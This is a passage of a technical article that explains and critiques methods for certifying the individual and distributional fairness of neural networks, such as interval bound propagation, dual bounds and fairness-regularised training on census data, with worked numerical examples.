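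The same programme can be used during training. The solver fixes one member of the pair as a person in the training data and searches for the similar person whose score differs most. The loss then includes the resulting gap. Benussi and colleagues trained a network with 100 hidden units this way on census data and certified a gap of at most 0.0007 for any pair within a fair distance of 0.2. The bound for the same network trained with SenSR was 0.042.

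A bound this low forces the network to give almost the same probability to people who work very different hours but have the same values for all categories, such as occupation. Suppose two such people are 4 units apart because of continuous features such as weekly hours. A chain of 20 steps of 0.2 connects them, so their scores can differ by at most 20 × 0.0007 = 0.014. The SenSR bound allows a difference of 0.84 over the same chain. Balanced accuracy does not reveal this effect, because the network can still place the two people on either side of a cut-off, as a linear model with shrunken weights can. However, its probabilities barely reflect how much those hours matter.

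Training is also very slow, because the solver must run for every person in every batch. Training a network with two layers of 16 units on 30,000 people's credit payment records took 710 minutes (the 12-hour run mentioned earlier), while SenSR took nine seconds. Benussi and colleagues list one graphics processor and a 20-core processor for these runs, although Wicker and colleagues mention several graphics processors.

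### A box around the people similar to Ana

Wicker and colleagues give up the guarantee for every possible pair and bound the local unfairness of one person at a time. They enclose the ellipsoid of similar people in a box whose sides are parallel to the feature axes. If S is the inverse of the fair distance's matrix M, then nobody within a fair distance δ of Ana can differ from her in feature i by more than

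δ · √Sᵢᵢ,

where Sᵢᵢ is the i-th diagonal entry of S.

This follows from the linear case. Feature i is a linear score with a weight of 1 on itself and 0 on the other features, and for these weights δ√(wᵀSw) equals δ√Sᵢᵢ. The linear formula is exact, so some person similar to Ana reaches this limit, and no smaller box of this kind contains everyone similar to her.

Wicker and colleagues prove the theorem with a change of units like the one used to derive the linear formula. They multiply by a matrix where they should multiply by the transpose of its inverse, but this error doesn't affect the result.

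For the income and savings example, S = [1, 0.8; 0.8, 1] and δ = 0.1, so both half-widths are 0.1. If Ana has an income of 1 and savings of 0.5, everyone similar to her has an income between 0.9 and 1.1 and savings between 0.4 and 0.6. The correlation of 0.8 doesn't affect the box because it appears only off the diagonal of S.

### Passing the box through the network

Interval bound propagation turns the range of each input into a range for each unit, one layer at a time. For every layer, it first converts the incoming ranges into midpoints m and half-widths r. With W for the layer's weights, b for its constants and σ for its activation function, the rules are:

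- New midpoints: m′ = Wm + b
- New half-widths: r′ = |W| r
- Outgoing ranges: from σ(m′ − r′) to σ(m′ + r′)

|W| is the matrix W with every weight made positive, because a negative weight widens a range as much as a positive one. The last rule requires an activation function that never decreases, which is true of ReLU and the sigmoid. Each layer needs two matrix multiplications instead of the one in ordinary scoring, so a bound costs roughly twice as much as a score. This is why training with such bounds takes minutes rather than hours.

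If the network chooses among several classes, its last step is a softmax, which converts raw outputs into probabilities that add up to 1. A class's probability is lowest when its own raw output is at its minimum and all the others are at their maximum, and highest when the reverse is true.

Take a small network with two ReLU units and inputs x₁ (income) and x₂ (savings):

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

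For Ana, x₁ + x₂ has a midpoint of 1.5 and x₁ − x₂ has a midpoint of 0.5. Both have a half-width of 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, so their ranges are 1.3 to 1.7 and 0.3 to 0.7. ReLU leaves these positive numbers unchanged. The output therefore has a lower bound of 1.3 − 0.7 = 0.6 and an upper bound of 1.7 − 0.3 = 1.4, a width of 0.8.

The true range is half as wide. When both units are positive, y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which lies between 0.8 and 1.2. Ana's output is 1, so her output and a similar person's differ by at most 0.2.

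Wicker and colleagues use the full width of the range as their bound. Local unfairness compares others only with Ana, so the distance from her output to the farther end of the range is enough for a bound. This change alone reduces the bound from 0.8 to 0.4.

The remaining error comes from treating the two units as independent. The output of 0.6 needs both x₁ + x₂ = 1.3 and x₁ − x₂ = 0.7. The first requires the lowest income and lowest savings in the box, but the second requires the highest income, so no one person can meet both conditions. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) attributes the looseness of interval propagation to the same cause. In its example, two units compute x₁ + 6x₂ and x₁ − 6x₂, and each has a range of −6 to 14. They reach 14 at opposite ends of the range of x₂, but interval propagation allows both to be 14 together. In deep networks, this error can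 build up because each layer starts from ranges that are already too wide.

### Tighter bounds

The bound is easy to tighten by skipping the box for the first layer. Each first-layer unit's total is a linear score, so the linear formula gives its exact half-width over the ellipsoid: 0.190 for weights (1, 1) and 0.063 for (1, −1), as before. Ordinary interval propagation through the rest of the network then gives an output half-width of 0.253 and a width of about 0.51, compared with 0.8 from the box. This method accounts for the correlation between income and savings, which the box ignores. It still treats the units as independent, but the resulting error is smaller.

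Linear bound propagation removes more of that error by tracking how each unit depends on the original features. If a ReLU unit is positive for everyone similar to the applicant, the method can replace the unit with its input. For Ana, the expression then simplifies to 2x₂ and the bound is exact.

The harder case is a unit whose input can have either sign. Suppose another applicant, Eva, has an income and savings of 0.5 each. Her output is also 1, but x₁ − x₂ ranges from −0.2 to 0.2 in her box. ReLU bends at zero, so the method encloses it in a triangle, the smallest convex set that contains this part of its graph. The top side of the triangle is the line 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.1. Because the network subtracts this unit, its output is at least

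(x₁ + x₂) − 0.5(x₁ − x₂) − 0.1 = 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.1.

The lowest value of this expression in the box is 0.7, so the gap below Eva's output is at most 0.3. Using the ellipsoid instead of the box narrows the range of x₁ − x₂ to ±0.063, which makes the triangle smaller and lowers the bound to 0.224.

The table shows the largest gap from each applicant's own output. To give the gaps in probability, it assumes that a sigmoid turns the output into a probability of repayment:

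| Method | Ana: raw gap | Ana: probability gap | Eva: raw gap | Eva: probability gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals, starting from the box | 0.40 | 0.085 | 0.40 | 0.085 |
| Exact first layer, then intervals | 0.25 | 0.053 | 0.25 | 0.053 |
| Linear bounds over the box | 0.20 | 0.041 | 0.30 | 0.063 |
| Linear bounds over the ellipsoid | 0.20 | 0.041 | 0.22 | 0.046 |
| True largest gap | 0.20 | 0.041 | 0.20 | 0.041 |

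With a tolerance of 0.05, the network is locally fair to both applicants. Interval propagation cannot prove this for either applicant, and only linear bounds over the ellipsoid prove it for both.

The size of the improvement in larger networks is known from image recognition, where researchers want to prove that small changes to a picture cannot change its classification. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covers changes whose total size is limited, whichever pixels change. These changes fill a ball. Standard linear methods use lines that are valid over a box around the ball. In n dimensions, the box's corners are √n times as far from the centre as the edge of the ball, so the bounds can be up to √n times too loose. SDP-CROWN keeps the slopes of the lines but recalculates their heights so that they need to hold only over the ball, which adds one parameter per layer.

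On a network with about 65,000 units, three leading linear methods proved that between 2.5% and 6% of the test images would stay correctly classified under every permitted change. SDP-CROWN proved this for 63.5% of the images, taking 73 seconds per image. Much of the gain did not require new lines, since a crude method that multiplies together the steepest possible slope of each layer proved it for 47.5% almost instantly.

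Chiu and colleagues extend their theorem to ellipsoids, though they did not test fairness. A developer can also apply the original method directly to a fair distance whose matrix M has an inverse. In the units u = Rv from the linear case, where R is the symmetric matrix whose square is M, the people similar to Ana fill a ball of radius δ. Multiplying the first layer's weights by R⁻¹ lets the network take inputs in those units. Semidefinite programming, a slower kind of convex optimisation, can give a still tighter bound. It tracks how every pair of neurons in a layer varies together, but its computing time grows with the cube of the layer's size, which rules it out for networks with more than about 10,000 neurons.

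Even with better bound propagation, a certificate covers only the person's neighbourhood. Zhang and Sun point out that guarantees from this kind of verifier hold only for small changes in the non-sensitive features, and that extending them to large changes rarely works in practice.

### How much of the box is empty

In two dimensions, an ellipsoid whose features are uncorrelated fills π/4, or 79%, of its box. A correlation of 0.8 makes the ellipsoid thinner and tilts it but leaves the box unchanged, so the share falls to 47%. In ten uncorrelated dimensions, the share is 0.25%. Wicker and colleagues show that the share falls faster than exponentially as dimensions are added, and confirm this by drawing random points. They warn that a fairness requirement based on the box could be too stringent in high dimensions.

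Benussi and colleagues align the box with the ellipsoid's axes, which removes the effect of correlation. Any ellipsoid then fills 79% of the box in two dimensions, but only 0.25% in ten.

These shares overstate how much the box loosens the bounds. For a linear score that gives equal weight to ten uncorrelated features on the same scale, the largest gap over the box is √10, or about 3.2, times the largest gap over the ellipsoid, although 99.75% of the box's volume lies outside the ellipsoid. No linear score on ten uncorrelated features has a higher ratio. When features are correlated, the ratio can exceed the square root of the number of features. The unit x₁ − x₂ in the small network uses only two features, but its half-width is 0.2 over the box and 0.063 over the ellipsoid, which is also a ratio of about 3.2.

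### Distances that ignore a direction

The box theorem does not apply to a fair distance that ignores some directions, because M then has no inverse. Wicker and colleagues use such a distance, with S set to the matrix that projects out the sensitive directions, but their formula uses S⁻¹, which does not exist. Benussi and colleagues describe the same projection but put S itself into the distance, as SenSR does.

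The difference matters for the box. In the earlier example, the fair distance projected out gender and the direction (0.6, 0.8) in income and weekly hours, so the projection's diagonal entries are 0 for gender, 0.64 for income and 0.36 for hours. With δ = 0.1, the formula as printed gives half-widths of 0, 0.08 and 0.06. Gender therefore cannot change within the box, although differences in gender should not count toward the fair distance. Tom, who differs from Ana by 0.6 in income and 0.8 in hours, is at fair distance zero from her but far outside the box. Because the box holds gender fixed, a model that scored all men at 0.9 and all women at 0.1 would have an unfairness bound of zero.

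The printed formula measures only how far people can move in the directions that count towards the distance. A sound bound must add movement along the ignored directions, up to whatever limits the features have. For a unit in the first layer with weights w, the half-width is at most

δ√(wᵀMw) + the sum of |wᵀv| · t over the ignored directions v,

where M is the projection, each v has length one and t is the furthest a person can move along it. For a 0-or-1 gender feature, t is 1. The programme of Benussi and colleagues has a natural way to handle this, because a direction with zero weight gets no limit from the fair distance and the solver can use the feature's whole permitted range.

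Another repair is to add a small number to each diagonal entry of M, which makes it invertible. Adding 0.01 in the example gives half-widths of 1 for gender, 0.605 for income and 0.802 for hours. The box now contains Tom and allows a change of gender. But the repaired distance grows with changes that originally added no distance, so someone ten times as far from Ana as Tom is, in the same direction, would be outside the box even though their original distance from Ana is zero.

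Wicker and colleagues illustrate their theorem with a distance computed from the spread of some artificial data, which has an inverse, so the box there is correct. They do not make clear how they resolved the conflict in the fairness experiments. If they used the formula as printed, their certificates do not cover changes to a purely sensitive feature such as gender, and cover too little movement in the features that correlate with it.

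## Bounding the average over all nearby populations

A bound on Ana's local unfairness covers her only as she appears in the data. Distributional individual fairness also covers populations in which Ana and everyone else have different features, as long as the average change stays within the shift budget γ. Wicker and colleagues note that finding the worst such population for a neural network is NP-hard even with one person in the data, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. They calculate an upper and a lower bound instead. The idea behind their upper bound is valid, but the search they use to evaluate it can stop at a value that is too low.

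### Sharing the budget

Wicker and colleagues give each person i a radius rᵢ, the furthest that person may move. Let Bᵢ(s) be the width of the output range that interval bound propagation finds for everyone within distance s of person i. The upper bound is

the largest average of Bᵢ(δ + rᵢ) over all radii rᵢ ≥ 0 whose average is at most γ.

(If the budget limits the average squared distance, the average of rᵢ² must be at most γ².)

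Suppose Ana moves a distance r to new features x′, and y is someone within δ of x′. By the triangle inequality, y is at most δ + r from Ana's original features, so x′ and y both lie in the ball of radius δ + r around those features. The range for that ball contains both their scores, so the gap between the scores is at most the width of the range. The same is true of everyone else, and the distances people move are one of the permitted sets of radii. The average local unfairness after any such move is therefore at most the largest average width.

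This argument needs the full width of the range. The distance from Ana's own output to the farther end is enough if she does not move, but not if she can. In the example of the four applicants, the score rises from 0.2 at position 2.4 to 0.8 at 2.6. Someone at 2.5 has a score of 0.5, and no score differs from theirs by more than 0.3. If they move to 2.4, their score falls to 0.2. With a similarity threshold of 0.2, they are now similar to someone at 2.6, whose score is 0.6 higher.

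The bound can be loose even when interval bound propagation makes no error. If a score depends on one feature and rises by 1 for each unit of it, everyone's local unfairness is δ, wherever they move. With δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.1, the usual settings in Wicker and colleagues' experiments, the true value is 0.05 but the upper bound is 2 × (0.05 + 0.1) = 0.30. The bound is this high because it treats everyone in a ball of radius 0.15 as similar, including people who are 0.30 apart. Bounding the gap between pairs directly, with two copies of the network as Benussi and colleagues do, would avoid this but takes far more computation.

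### Two distances in one sum

Adding δ and r makes sense only if both are measured with the same distance. Wicker and colleagues measure similarity with the fair distance but movement with an ordinary norm of the change in features.

Suppose the matrix S, the inverse of the fair distance's matrix, has a diagonal entry of 0.36 for weekly hours. With δ = 0.05 and r = 0.1, the box formula gives a half-width of 0.15 × √0.36 = 0.09 for hours. But Ana can change her hours by 0.1, and someone similar to her can differ by another 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03, which puts that person 0.13 from Ana's original hours and outside the box. A half-width of δ√Sᵢᵢ + r for each feature i is always large enough.

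Another solution is to measure movement with the fair distance too, as Yurochkin and colleagues do. The sum δ + r is then correct. However, changes that the fair distance ignores, such as a change of gender, use none of the budget, so every ball has to include them.

### The lower bound

The average unfairness of any population within the budget is a lower bound on the worst-case average. Wicker and colleagues start with random changes to people's features that stay within the budget, then use gradient search to adjust each person's features in the direction that raises their local unfairness. If the changes exceed the budget, a further step can shrink them to fit. For each person, an inner search looks for the similar person whose score differs most from theirs.

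The result is a valid lower bound wherever the search stops, provided that the people it compares are similar. Wicker and colleagues describe an inner search over the box, which also contains dissimilar people. For the linear score income minus savings, with a correlation of 0.8 and δ = 0.1, the largest gap is 0.2 in the box but only 0.063 between similar people. The supposed lower bound could therefore be about three times the true value. Restricting the search to the ellipsoid of similar people fixes this.

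When Wicker and colleagues raised γ from 0.01 to 0.2 on a network with two layers of 16 units, the gap between the upper and lower bounds grew to almost a factor of ten. Some of the gap comes from the upper bound, because the balls it uses grow with the budget. The lower bound may also be too low, since a gradient search can miss the worst population.

### Why the search for the upper bound can fail

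Any set of moves gives a lower bound, but the upper bound requires the best possible radii, because with any others the average width may be below the true worst case. Wicker and colleagues argue that their search reaches the global maximum because the problem is quasi-convex. A function is quasi-convex if its value between two points is never higher than the larger of its values at those points. This is true of any function of one variable that never decreases, such as the width Bᵢ as the ball grows.

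With one person, the best radius is the whole budget, so no search is needed. This argument fails with more people, because the sum of two quasi-convex functions is not always quasi-convex. For example, √r₁ and √r₂ are both quasi-convex, but their sum is 1 at (1, 0) and (0, 1) and about 1.41 halfway between them.

A more serious problem is that the theory Wicker and colleagues cite is about minimising. *Convergence Rates of Subgradient Methods for Quasi-convex Optimization Problems* (Hu, Li and Yu, 2019) proves that certain step-by-step methods approach the lowest value of a quasi-convex function, but the upper bound requires the highest value. Walking downhill in a bowl leads to the bottom from any starting point, but walking uphill can lead to different points on the rim, some of which may be much higher than others.

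Two people are enough to show the difference. Let their radii add up to at most 1, so γ = 0.5. The first person's width is 0.3r. The second's is zero up to r = 0.9, rises steadily to 1 at r = 1 and stays there. If a search starts with both radii at 0.5, a slightly larger radius increases the first person's width but not the second's. The search therefore moves to radii of 1 for the first person and 0 for the second, where the average width is 0.3/2 = 0.15. Swapping these radii gives an average of 1/2 = 0.5. Both widths and their sum are convex up to r = 1, so the failure does not depend on the problem with sums.

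Neural networks can produce this pattern. A ReLU unit whose input is well below zero does not affect the output range until the ball is large enough to make the input positive. The range can then widen quickly.

Wicker and colleagues tested their search on three sets of US census data, using 50 people and five differently trained networks for each set. They compared its results with a "numerically optimal solution" based on 500 possible radii per person. The search ended below this benchmark in six of the 15 comparisons, by up to 0.033. The values averaged about 0.3, and Wicker and colleagues consider errors of around 0.01 acceptable.

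Any shortfall matters for a certificate, because it means the search missed the maximum and the proof does not apply to the number it returned. That number may still be above the true unfairness, since interval widths usually overestimate the gaps. In the other nine comparisons, the search result exceeded the benchmark by up to 0.113. If both calculations respected the budget, the benchmark was not the maximum, and the real shortfalls could be larger. Wicker and colleagues say they enumerated every permitted combination of radii, but the settings they give allow more than 10⁷⁰ combinations, far too many to try one by one.

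They also mention branch and bound, which repeatedly divides the possible radii into smaller sets and discards those that cannot contain the maximum. This would find the right radii, but more slowly.

### Moving part of a person

Even the best radii do not quite cover all the nearby populations in the definition, because they only allow each observed person to change as a whole. In a real population, some people who now resemble Ana could change while others stay the same.

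This is why the formula gives 0.300 instead of 0.327 for the four applicants, with a threshold of 0.5 and a budget of 0.1. The supposed certificate is too low even though the widths and the maximum are both exact.

The main proof by Wicker and colleagues assumes that a nearby population has the same number of equally weighted people as the data. They offer a second proof for all populations, in which they claim that everyone in a nearby population must lie in balls around the observed people, with radii that fit the budget. But their inequality bounds the Wasserstein distance in terms of the radii, and the claim needs a bound on the radii in terms of the distance.

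Limiting the average movement does not limit how far any individual can move, as an example in Gao and Kleywegt (2016), *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, shows. If everyone starts at the same point and a share q of them moves a distance of γ/q while the rest stay put, the average movement is γ, however small q is. With a budget of γ = 0.1, 1% of the population can move 10 units.

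Gao and Kleywegt also show that the error is small in a large data set. When a worst population exists, there is one that moves every observed person whole, except for at most one who is split between two places. Moving that person entirely to the nearer place keeps the population within the budget and lowers the average by at most the largest possible local unfairness divided by the number of people.

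For the four applicants, this limit is 0.6/4 = 0.15, compared with an actual difference of 0.027. Wicker and colleagues' main experiments used 1,000 people, which makes the limit 0.001. If the search had found the maximum, adding this limit to their certificate of 0.042 would give 0.043. For the 50 people in the convergence test, the limit is 0.02.

### An upper bound that is always safe

Duality solves both problems. Instead of dividing a budget between people, charge each of them λ per unit of movement. For any λ ≥ 0, the average local unfairness in every population within the budget is at most

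λγ + the average over observed people i of max over r ≥ 0 of [Bᵢ(δ + r) − λr].

This follows from weak duality, which still applies when a person's weight is split and the parts are moved separately. A part moved a distance r from person i has a local unfairness of at most Bᵢ(δ + r), so this width can serve as the gain. The bound holds even if λ is chosen badly, though it is then higher than necessary.

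In the example with two people, take λ = 1. The first person's width minus λr is 0.3r − r, which has a maximum of zero at r = 0. The second person's maximum is also zero, reached at r = 0 and r = 1. The bound is therefore 1 × 0.5 + 0 = 0.5, which equals the true maximum. Any λ from 0.3 to 1 gives the same bound, while λ = 2 gives a valid but useless bound of 1.

For the four applicants, the widths are exact, so the best λ again gives 0.327, the correct value for the definition.

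Each maximum involves only one unknown, the radius, so a program can bound it using a grid of radii. Between two neighbouring grid points, the width is at most its value at the upper point, and the charge is at least its value at the lower point. Subtracting the second value from the first gives an upper bound for the interval, and the largest of these bounds can safely replace the maximum. With grid points 0.01 apart, the bound for the four applicants rises from 0.327 to 0.331. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the grid can stop at r = 1/λ, because the charge exceeds any possible width beyond that point.

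With 1,000 people and 500 radii each, this means running interval bound propagation 500,000 times, which is about as much work as scoring a million people. The program can reuse the widths for every λ. The bound is also a convex function of λ, so its lowest value is easy to find.

Gao and Kleywegt's result implies that, with the best λ, this bound exceeds the true maximum of Wicker and colleagues' formula by at most the largest width divided by the number of people, or 0.001 for 1,000 people, apart from the grid error. It doesn't tighten the widths themselves, so the bound for the one-feature linear score remains 0.30. The two distances must still be compatible. The guarantee covers populations near the observed sample, and that sample may differ from the population it came from.

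### Comparison with bounds on the loss

*Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) derives a similar bound on the highest average loss in a nearby population, also using the fact that any λ gives a valid upper bound. However, its maximum for each person runs over all the person's features, and the method needs conditions under which a gradient search reliably finds that maximum.

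The loss has to be smooth, meaning that there is a limit (a Lipschitz constant) on how fast its gradient can change. If λ is large enough compared with this limit, and the penalty is λ times the squared distance, the loss minus the penalty has a single peak. A large λ corresponds to a small budget, so the method can certify only small to moderate shifts. In an experiment with handwritten digits, the single-peak condition held for 98% of the training images.

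For ReLU networks, whose slopes change abruptly, Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the maximum is NP-hard. Local unfairness causes a similar difficulty even when the network is smooth, because the slope of local unfairness can jump when a different person becomes the one whose score differs most. The bound based on radii doesn't require smoothness. It replaces the search over all features with interval bound propagation, which is fast and gives a valid but often loose bound.

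*Tight Robustness Certificates and Wasserstein Distributional Attacks for Deep Neural Networks* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) bounds the worst average loss by the ordinary average plus the budget times a constant that reflects the network's steepest slope. A ReLU network consists of linear pieces, one for each pattern of active and inactive units, so in principle a program could find the steepest slope by checking every piece. A network with two layers of 256 units, the size that Wicker and colleagues use, has up to 2⁵¹² patterns, though many may never occur.

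The steepest slope may also be irrelevant to the people in the data. Le and colleagues give an example in which the loss has a slope of 1 near zero and 0.5 further out, and the only person is at 2, where the slope is 0.5. The worst average loss grows by only half the budget, but the bound grows by the full budget. Le and colleagues prove that their bound is exact under a condition that requires the steepest piece to continue forever in its steepest direction. If scores lie between 0 and 1, local unfairness can never exceed 1, so it can't satisfy this condition.

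They also construct attacks that split each data point in two and move the parts by different distances. These attacks find worse populations than standard attacks, which move every point by the same amount. Splitting points could also improve Wicker and colleagues' lower bound, which moves each person's data point without splitting it.

*Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) uses the most the loss could rise for anyone who moves at most a distance t, instead of the steepest slope. Plotted against t, this maximum rise is a growing curve. The lowest concave curve (one that bends only downwards) on or above it gives the most the average loss can rise when the average movement is t. The theorem allows any loss, so local unfairness can be used as the loss.

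For the four applicants, the largest possible rise in anyone's local unfairness is 0.3 at a distance of 0.1 and 0.6 at a distance of 1.1. The concave curve joins these two points with a straight line. At a budget of 0.1, the upper bound is the current average of 0.15 plus 0.3, or 0.45. In Chu's lower bound, each person gets an equal share of the budget, but part of a person can use all of that share, which produces 0.321.

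The table compares these methods for two budgets, with local unfairness in place of the loss. The last row uses 3, the steepest slope of local unfairness in the example:

| | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best radii for whole people | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| Chu's lower bound | 0.321 | 0.342 |
| True worst average | 0.327 | 0.382 |
| Dual bound with the best λ | 0.327 | 0.382 |
| Chu's upper bound | 0.450 | 0.480 |
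| Current average plus steepest slope × γ | 0.450 | 0.750 |

Doubling the budget doesn't change the result for whole people, because it still doesn't allow enough movement to bring the applicant at 1 close to the rise. The bound from the steepest slope reaches 0.75, although nobody's local unfairness can exceed 0.6. Chu's upper bound is looser than the dual bound because it assumes that, at each distance, everyone is as sensitive to movement as the most sensitive person. The dual bound uses a separate curve for each person, and in this example the curves are exact. For a neural network, interval bound propagation would make the curves too high, which would raise the dual bound.

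## Adding the bounds to the training loss

A developer who trains a neural network in the ordinary way and then bounds its unfairness usually gets a useless answer, because nothing in the training kept the bound low. Wicker and colleagues therefore put the bounds into the training loss. They propose three losses, each of which adds an unfairness term, multiplied by the fairness weight α, to the ordinary loss. The unfairness terms are:

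- **F-IBP:** the average upper bound on people's local unfairness, from interval bound propagation. This ignores population shift.
- **L-DIF:** the lower bound on distributional unfairness, from a gradient search for the worst population within the shift budget γ.
- **U-DIF:** the upper bound on distributional unfairness, which enlarges the region around each person by a share of the budget.

F-IBP closely resembles the earlier training method of Benussi and colleagues, with interval bound propagation in place of their mixed-integer solver.

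### One training step

A step of F-IBP training works like this:

1. Draw a small random batch of people and calculate the ordinary loss on their scores.
2. Put a box around each person that contains everyone within fair distance δ.
3. Pass each box through the network to get a range of scores, and take the width of the range.
4. Average the widths, multiply by α and add the result to the ordinary loss.
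5. Calculate how the total changes with each weight in the network, and move every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it.

Step 5 requires the slope of the width with respect to each weight. The width is computed using multiplications, additions, absolute values and activation functions. These all have slopes except at isolated kinks, such as ReLU at zero, where the software assigns one. The chain rule combines these slopes, as it does for the ordinary loss.

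The small network y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) shows the effect. Ana's income x₁ and savings x₂ can each vary by 0.1 in either direction, and both units stay positive throughout her box. Each unit then adds to the width 0.2 times the size of its output weight times the total size of its two input weights. All the weights have size 1, so the width is 0.2 × (2 + 2) = 0.8. Shrinking an input weight slightly lowers the width by 0.2 times the change, and shrinking an output weight slightly lowers it by 0.4 times the change. If α times the step size is 0.1, one step on the fairness term alone reduces the input weights to size 0.98 and the output weights to size 0.96, and the width falls to about 0.75. The ordinary loss also moves the weights towards values that predict the outcomes well.

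For U-DIF, the program must also search for the radii that maximize the average width. It can then hold those radii fixed while it computes the gradients. For L-DIF, the program first shifts the data for each individual in the batch to values where unfairness is high, then reduces the gaps it finds there.

Wicker and colleagues offer L-DIF partly because the upper bound may be useless at the start of training, which makes it hard to reduce. Suppose the network's raw output can lie anywhere between −8 and 8, and a sigmoid turns it into a probability. The range of probabilities then has a width of 0.999. Narrowing the raw range slightly changes this width over 700 times less than it would if the raw range were −0.2 to 0.2, so training gets almost no signal. Benussi and colleagues instead leave out the fairness term for the first half of training.

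### Which part is convex

Zhang and Sun describe U-DIF as adding a convex approximation of fairness constraints to the training loss. The box is a convex set of people's features, but the loss is not a convex function of the network's weights.

The width of the output range is not a convex function of the weights, even with one hidden unit. Let the score be v × ReLU(wx), with x between 1 and 2. The width is 0 when w = 2 and v = 0, and also when w = 0 and v = 2. Halfway between these settings, at w = v = 1, the width is 1, but a convex function can't be higher halfway between two points than it is at both of them.

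The convex penalty for linear models let training reliably find the best weights. With a neural network, training may stop at weights far from the best. The bound on local unfairness is still valid for those weights because interval bound propagation works for any fixed network.

### Results on census data

Wicker and colleagues tested the losses on three prediction tasks that Ding, Hardt and colleagues built from US census surveys in *Retiring Adult* (2021). The tasks are to predict whether a working person earns more than $50,000 a year (Income), whether a person aged 16 to 90 has a job (Employment), and whether a person under 65 with an income below $30,000 has public health insurance (Coverage).

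The networks had two layers of 256 units, and gender was the protected attribute. The bounds use a similarity threshold of δ = 0.05, a shift budget of γ = 0.1 and 1,000 people from the test data. (The paper's appendix lists 0.02 and 0.025 as the settings for the networks, so the training may have used smaller values than the test.) The first row of the table gives the accuracy of always guessing the more common answer, from Ding and colleagues. Its unfairness is zero because everyone gets the same score. The other rows give each network's accuracy and the upper bound on its distributional unfairness:

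| | Income: accuracy | Income: bound | Employment: accuracy | Employment: bound | Coverage: accuracy | Coverage: bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer for everyone | 63.1% | 0 | 56.7% | 0 | 70.2% | 0 |
| Gender removed | 82.0% | 1.000 | 80.9% | 0.999 | 72.1% | 1.000 |
| SenSR | 78.2% | 0.995 | 74.3% | 0.639 | 70.9% | 0.899 |
| F-IBP | 77.1% | 0.130 | 74.3% | 0.178 | 69.9% | 0.288 |
| L-DIF | 76.3% | 0.095 | 73.8% | 0.091 | 69.8% | 0.136 |
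| U-DIF | 72.5% | 0.042 | 72.4% | 0.067 | 68.1% | 0.071 |

On Income, the network without gender beats the constant guess by 18.9 percentage points, while the network trained with U-DIF, the strictest loss, beats it by 9.4, half as much. On Employment, U-DIF keeps about two-thirds of the margin over the constant guess. F-IBP does well there, matching SenSR's accuracy with a bound less than a third as high.

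On Coverage, none of the three new losses is more accurate than the constant guess, which is also perfectly fair by this measure. Even the network without gender is only 1.9 points more accurate than the guess, so there was little advantage to lose. Higher accuracy is possible on this task, since Ding and colleagues reached 78.5% with boosted decision trees. Comparisons with their figures are rough because those figures are for the whole country in 2018, while Wicker and colleagues used data from 2015 to 2021.

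L-DIF has a lower bound than F-IBP on every task and reduces accuracy by less than one point. This is surprising because the L-DIF formula relies on gradient searches, as SenSR does, and SenSR's bounds are far higher. One possible explanation is that the software calculated interval widths around the moved people instead of searching for the similar person with the most different score. A low L-DIF term during training does not prove that the model is fair, but the table's L-DIF figures come from the same upper-bound calculation as the others.

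The appendix does not list the fairness weight α, and the table has only one result per loss, so it is unclear whether U-DIF with a lower α would have matched F-IBP's accuracy with a smaller bound. The weaknesses of the bounds also affect these figures, since the search for the best radii can stop too early and the box may hold gender fixed.

### Why a bound near 1 does not show unfairness

Scores in this experiment are probabilities, so no two can differ by more than 1, and a bound of 1 holds for every network. The bound of 1.000 for the network without gender therefore means that the method could prove nothing about it. Showing that the network is unfair would require finding similar people whose scores differ widely.

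Two networks can give the same scores but have different bounds. For Ana and everyone in her box, the small network's output equals 2x₂, but interval bound propagation gives a width of 0.8 because it treats the two units as independent. A network with the single unit ReLU(2x₂) has the same outputs for these people but a width of 0.4. Training on the bound therefore favours networks that are easy to analyse as well as networks that are fair.

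This puts SenSR at a disadvantage in the table, because its training did nothing to make interval bounds tight. Benussi and colleagues had used their slower method to prove a bound of only 0.042 for a smaller SenSR network on older census data. The table is good evidence that the new losses produce networks with much lower provable bounds, but weaker evidence about how much fairer those networks are.

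### Training time and group fairness

Speed is the clearest gain. On a laptop, F-IBP trained networks with more than 4,000 hidden units in less than five minutes, and L-DIF trained networks with up to 4,096 in less than an hour. Wicker and colleagues report that Benussi and colleagues' method took up to ten hours to train networks with 64 units on a more powerful machine, but they used the published times instead of rerunning the method. Training took about three hours on average in Benussi and colleagues' main comparison.

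The approximation is faster than the mixed-integer solver partly because it accepts a looser bound, while the solver looks for the actual worst similar person. Wicker and colleagues found that their upper bound rose steadily as the network grew. They attribute this to the approximation getting worse with size, and not necessarily to larger networks being less fair. A large network that can be trained quickly may therefore still lack a useful certificate.

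Wicker and colleagues also measured demographic parity between men and women, along with two other kinds of group fairness. Equal opportunity compares the rates of positive predictions only among people whose true outcome is positive, and equalised odds also compares them among people whose true outcome is negative. The table shows the gaps for ordinary training and U-DIF:

| | Income: ordinary | Income: U-DIF | Employment: ordinary | Employment: U-DIF | Coverage: ordinary | Coverage: U-DIF |
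|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 0.074 | 0.000 | 0.012 | 0.009 | 0.006 | 0.028 |
| Equal opportunity | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.054 |
| Equalised odds | 0.027 | 0.094 | 0.103 | 0.082 | 0.023 | 0.064 |

U-DIF gives a smaller group fairness gap than ordinary training in five of these nine comparisons, L-DIF in three and F-IBP in two. Wicker and colleagues conclude that training for distributional fairness improves group fairness "more often than not", which here is true only of U-DIF. On Coverage, all three losses made every gap larger. A developer who also cares about group fairness has to measure it separately.

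### CertiFair

*CertiFair* aims for global fairness in yes-or-no decisions. Two people are similar if each of their features differs by no more than a limit set for that feature, and similar people must get the same decision. The narrower of its two definitions lets only the sensitive feature differ, while the broader one also allows small differences in numerical features such as age.

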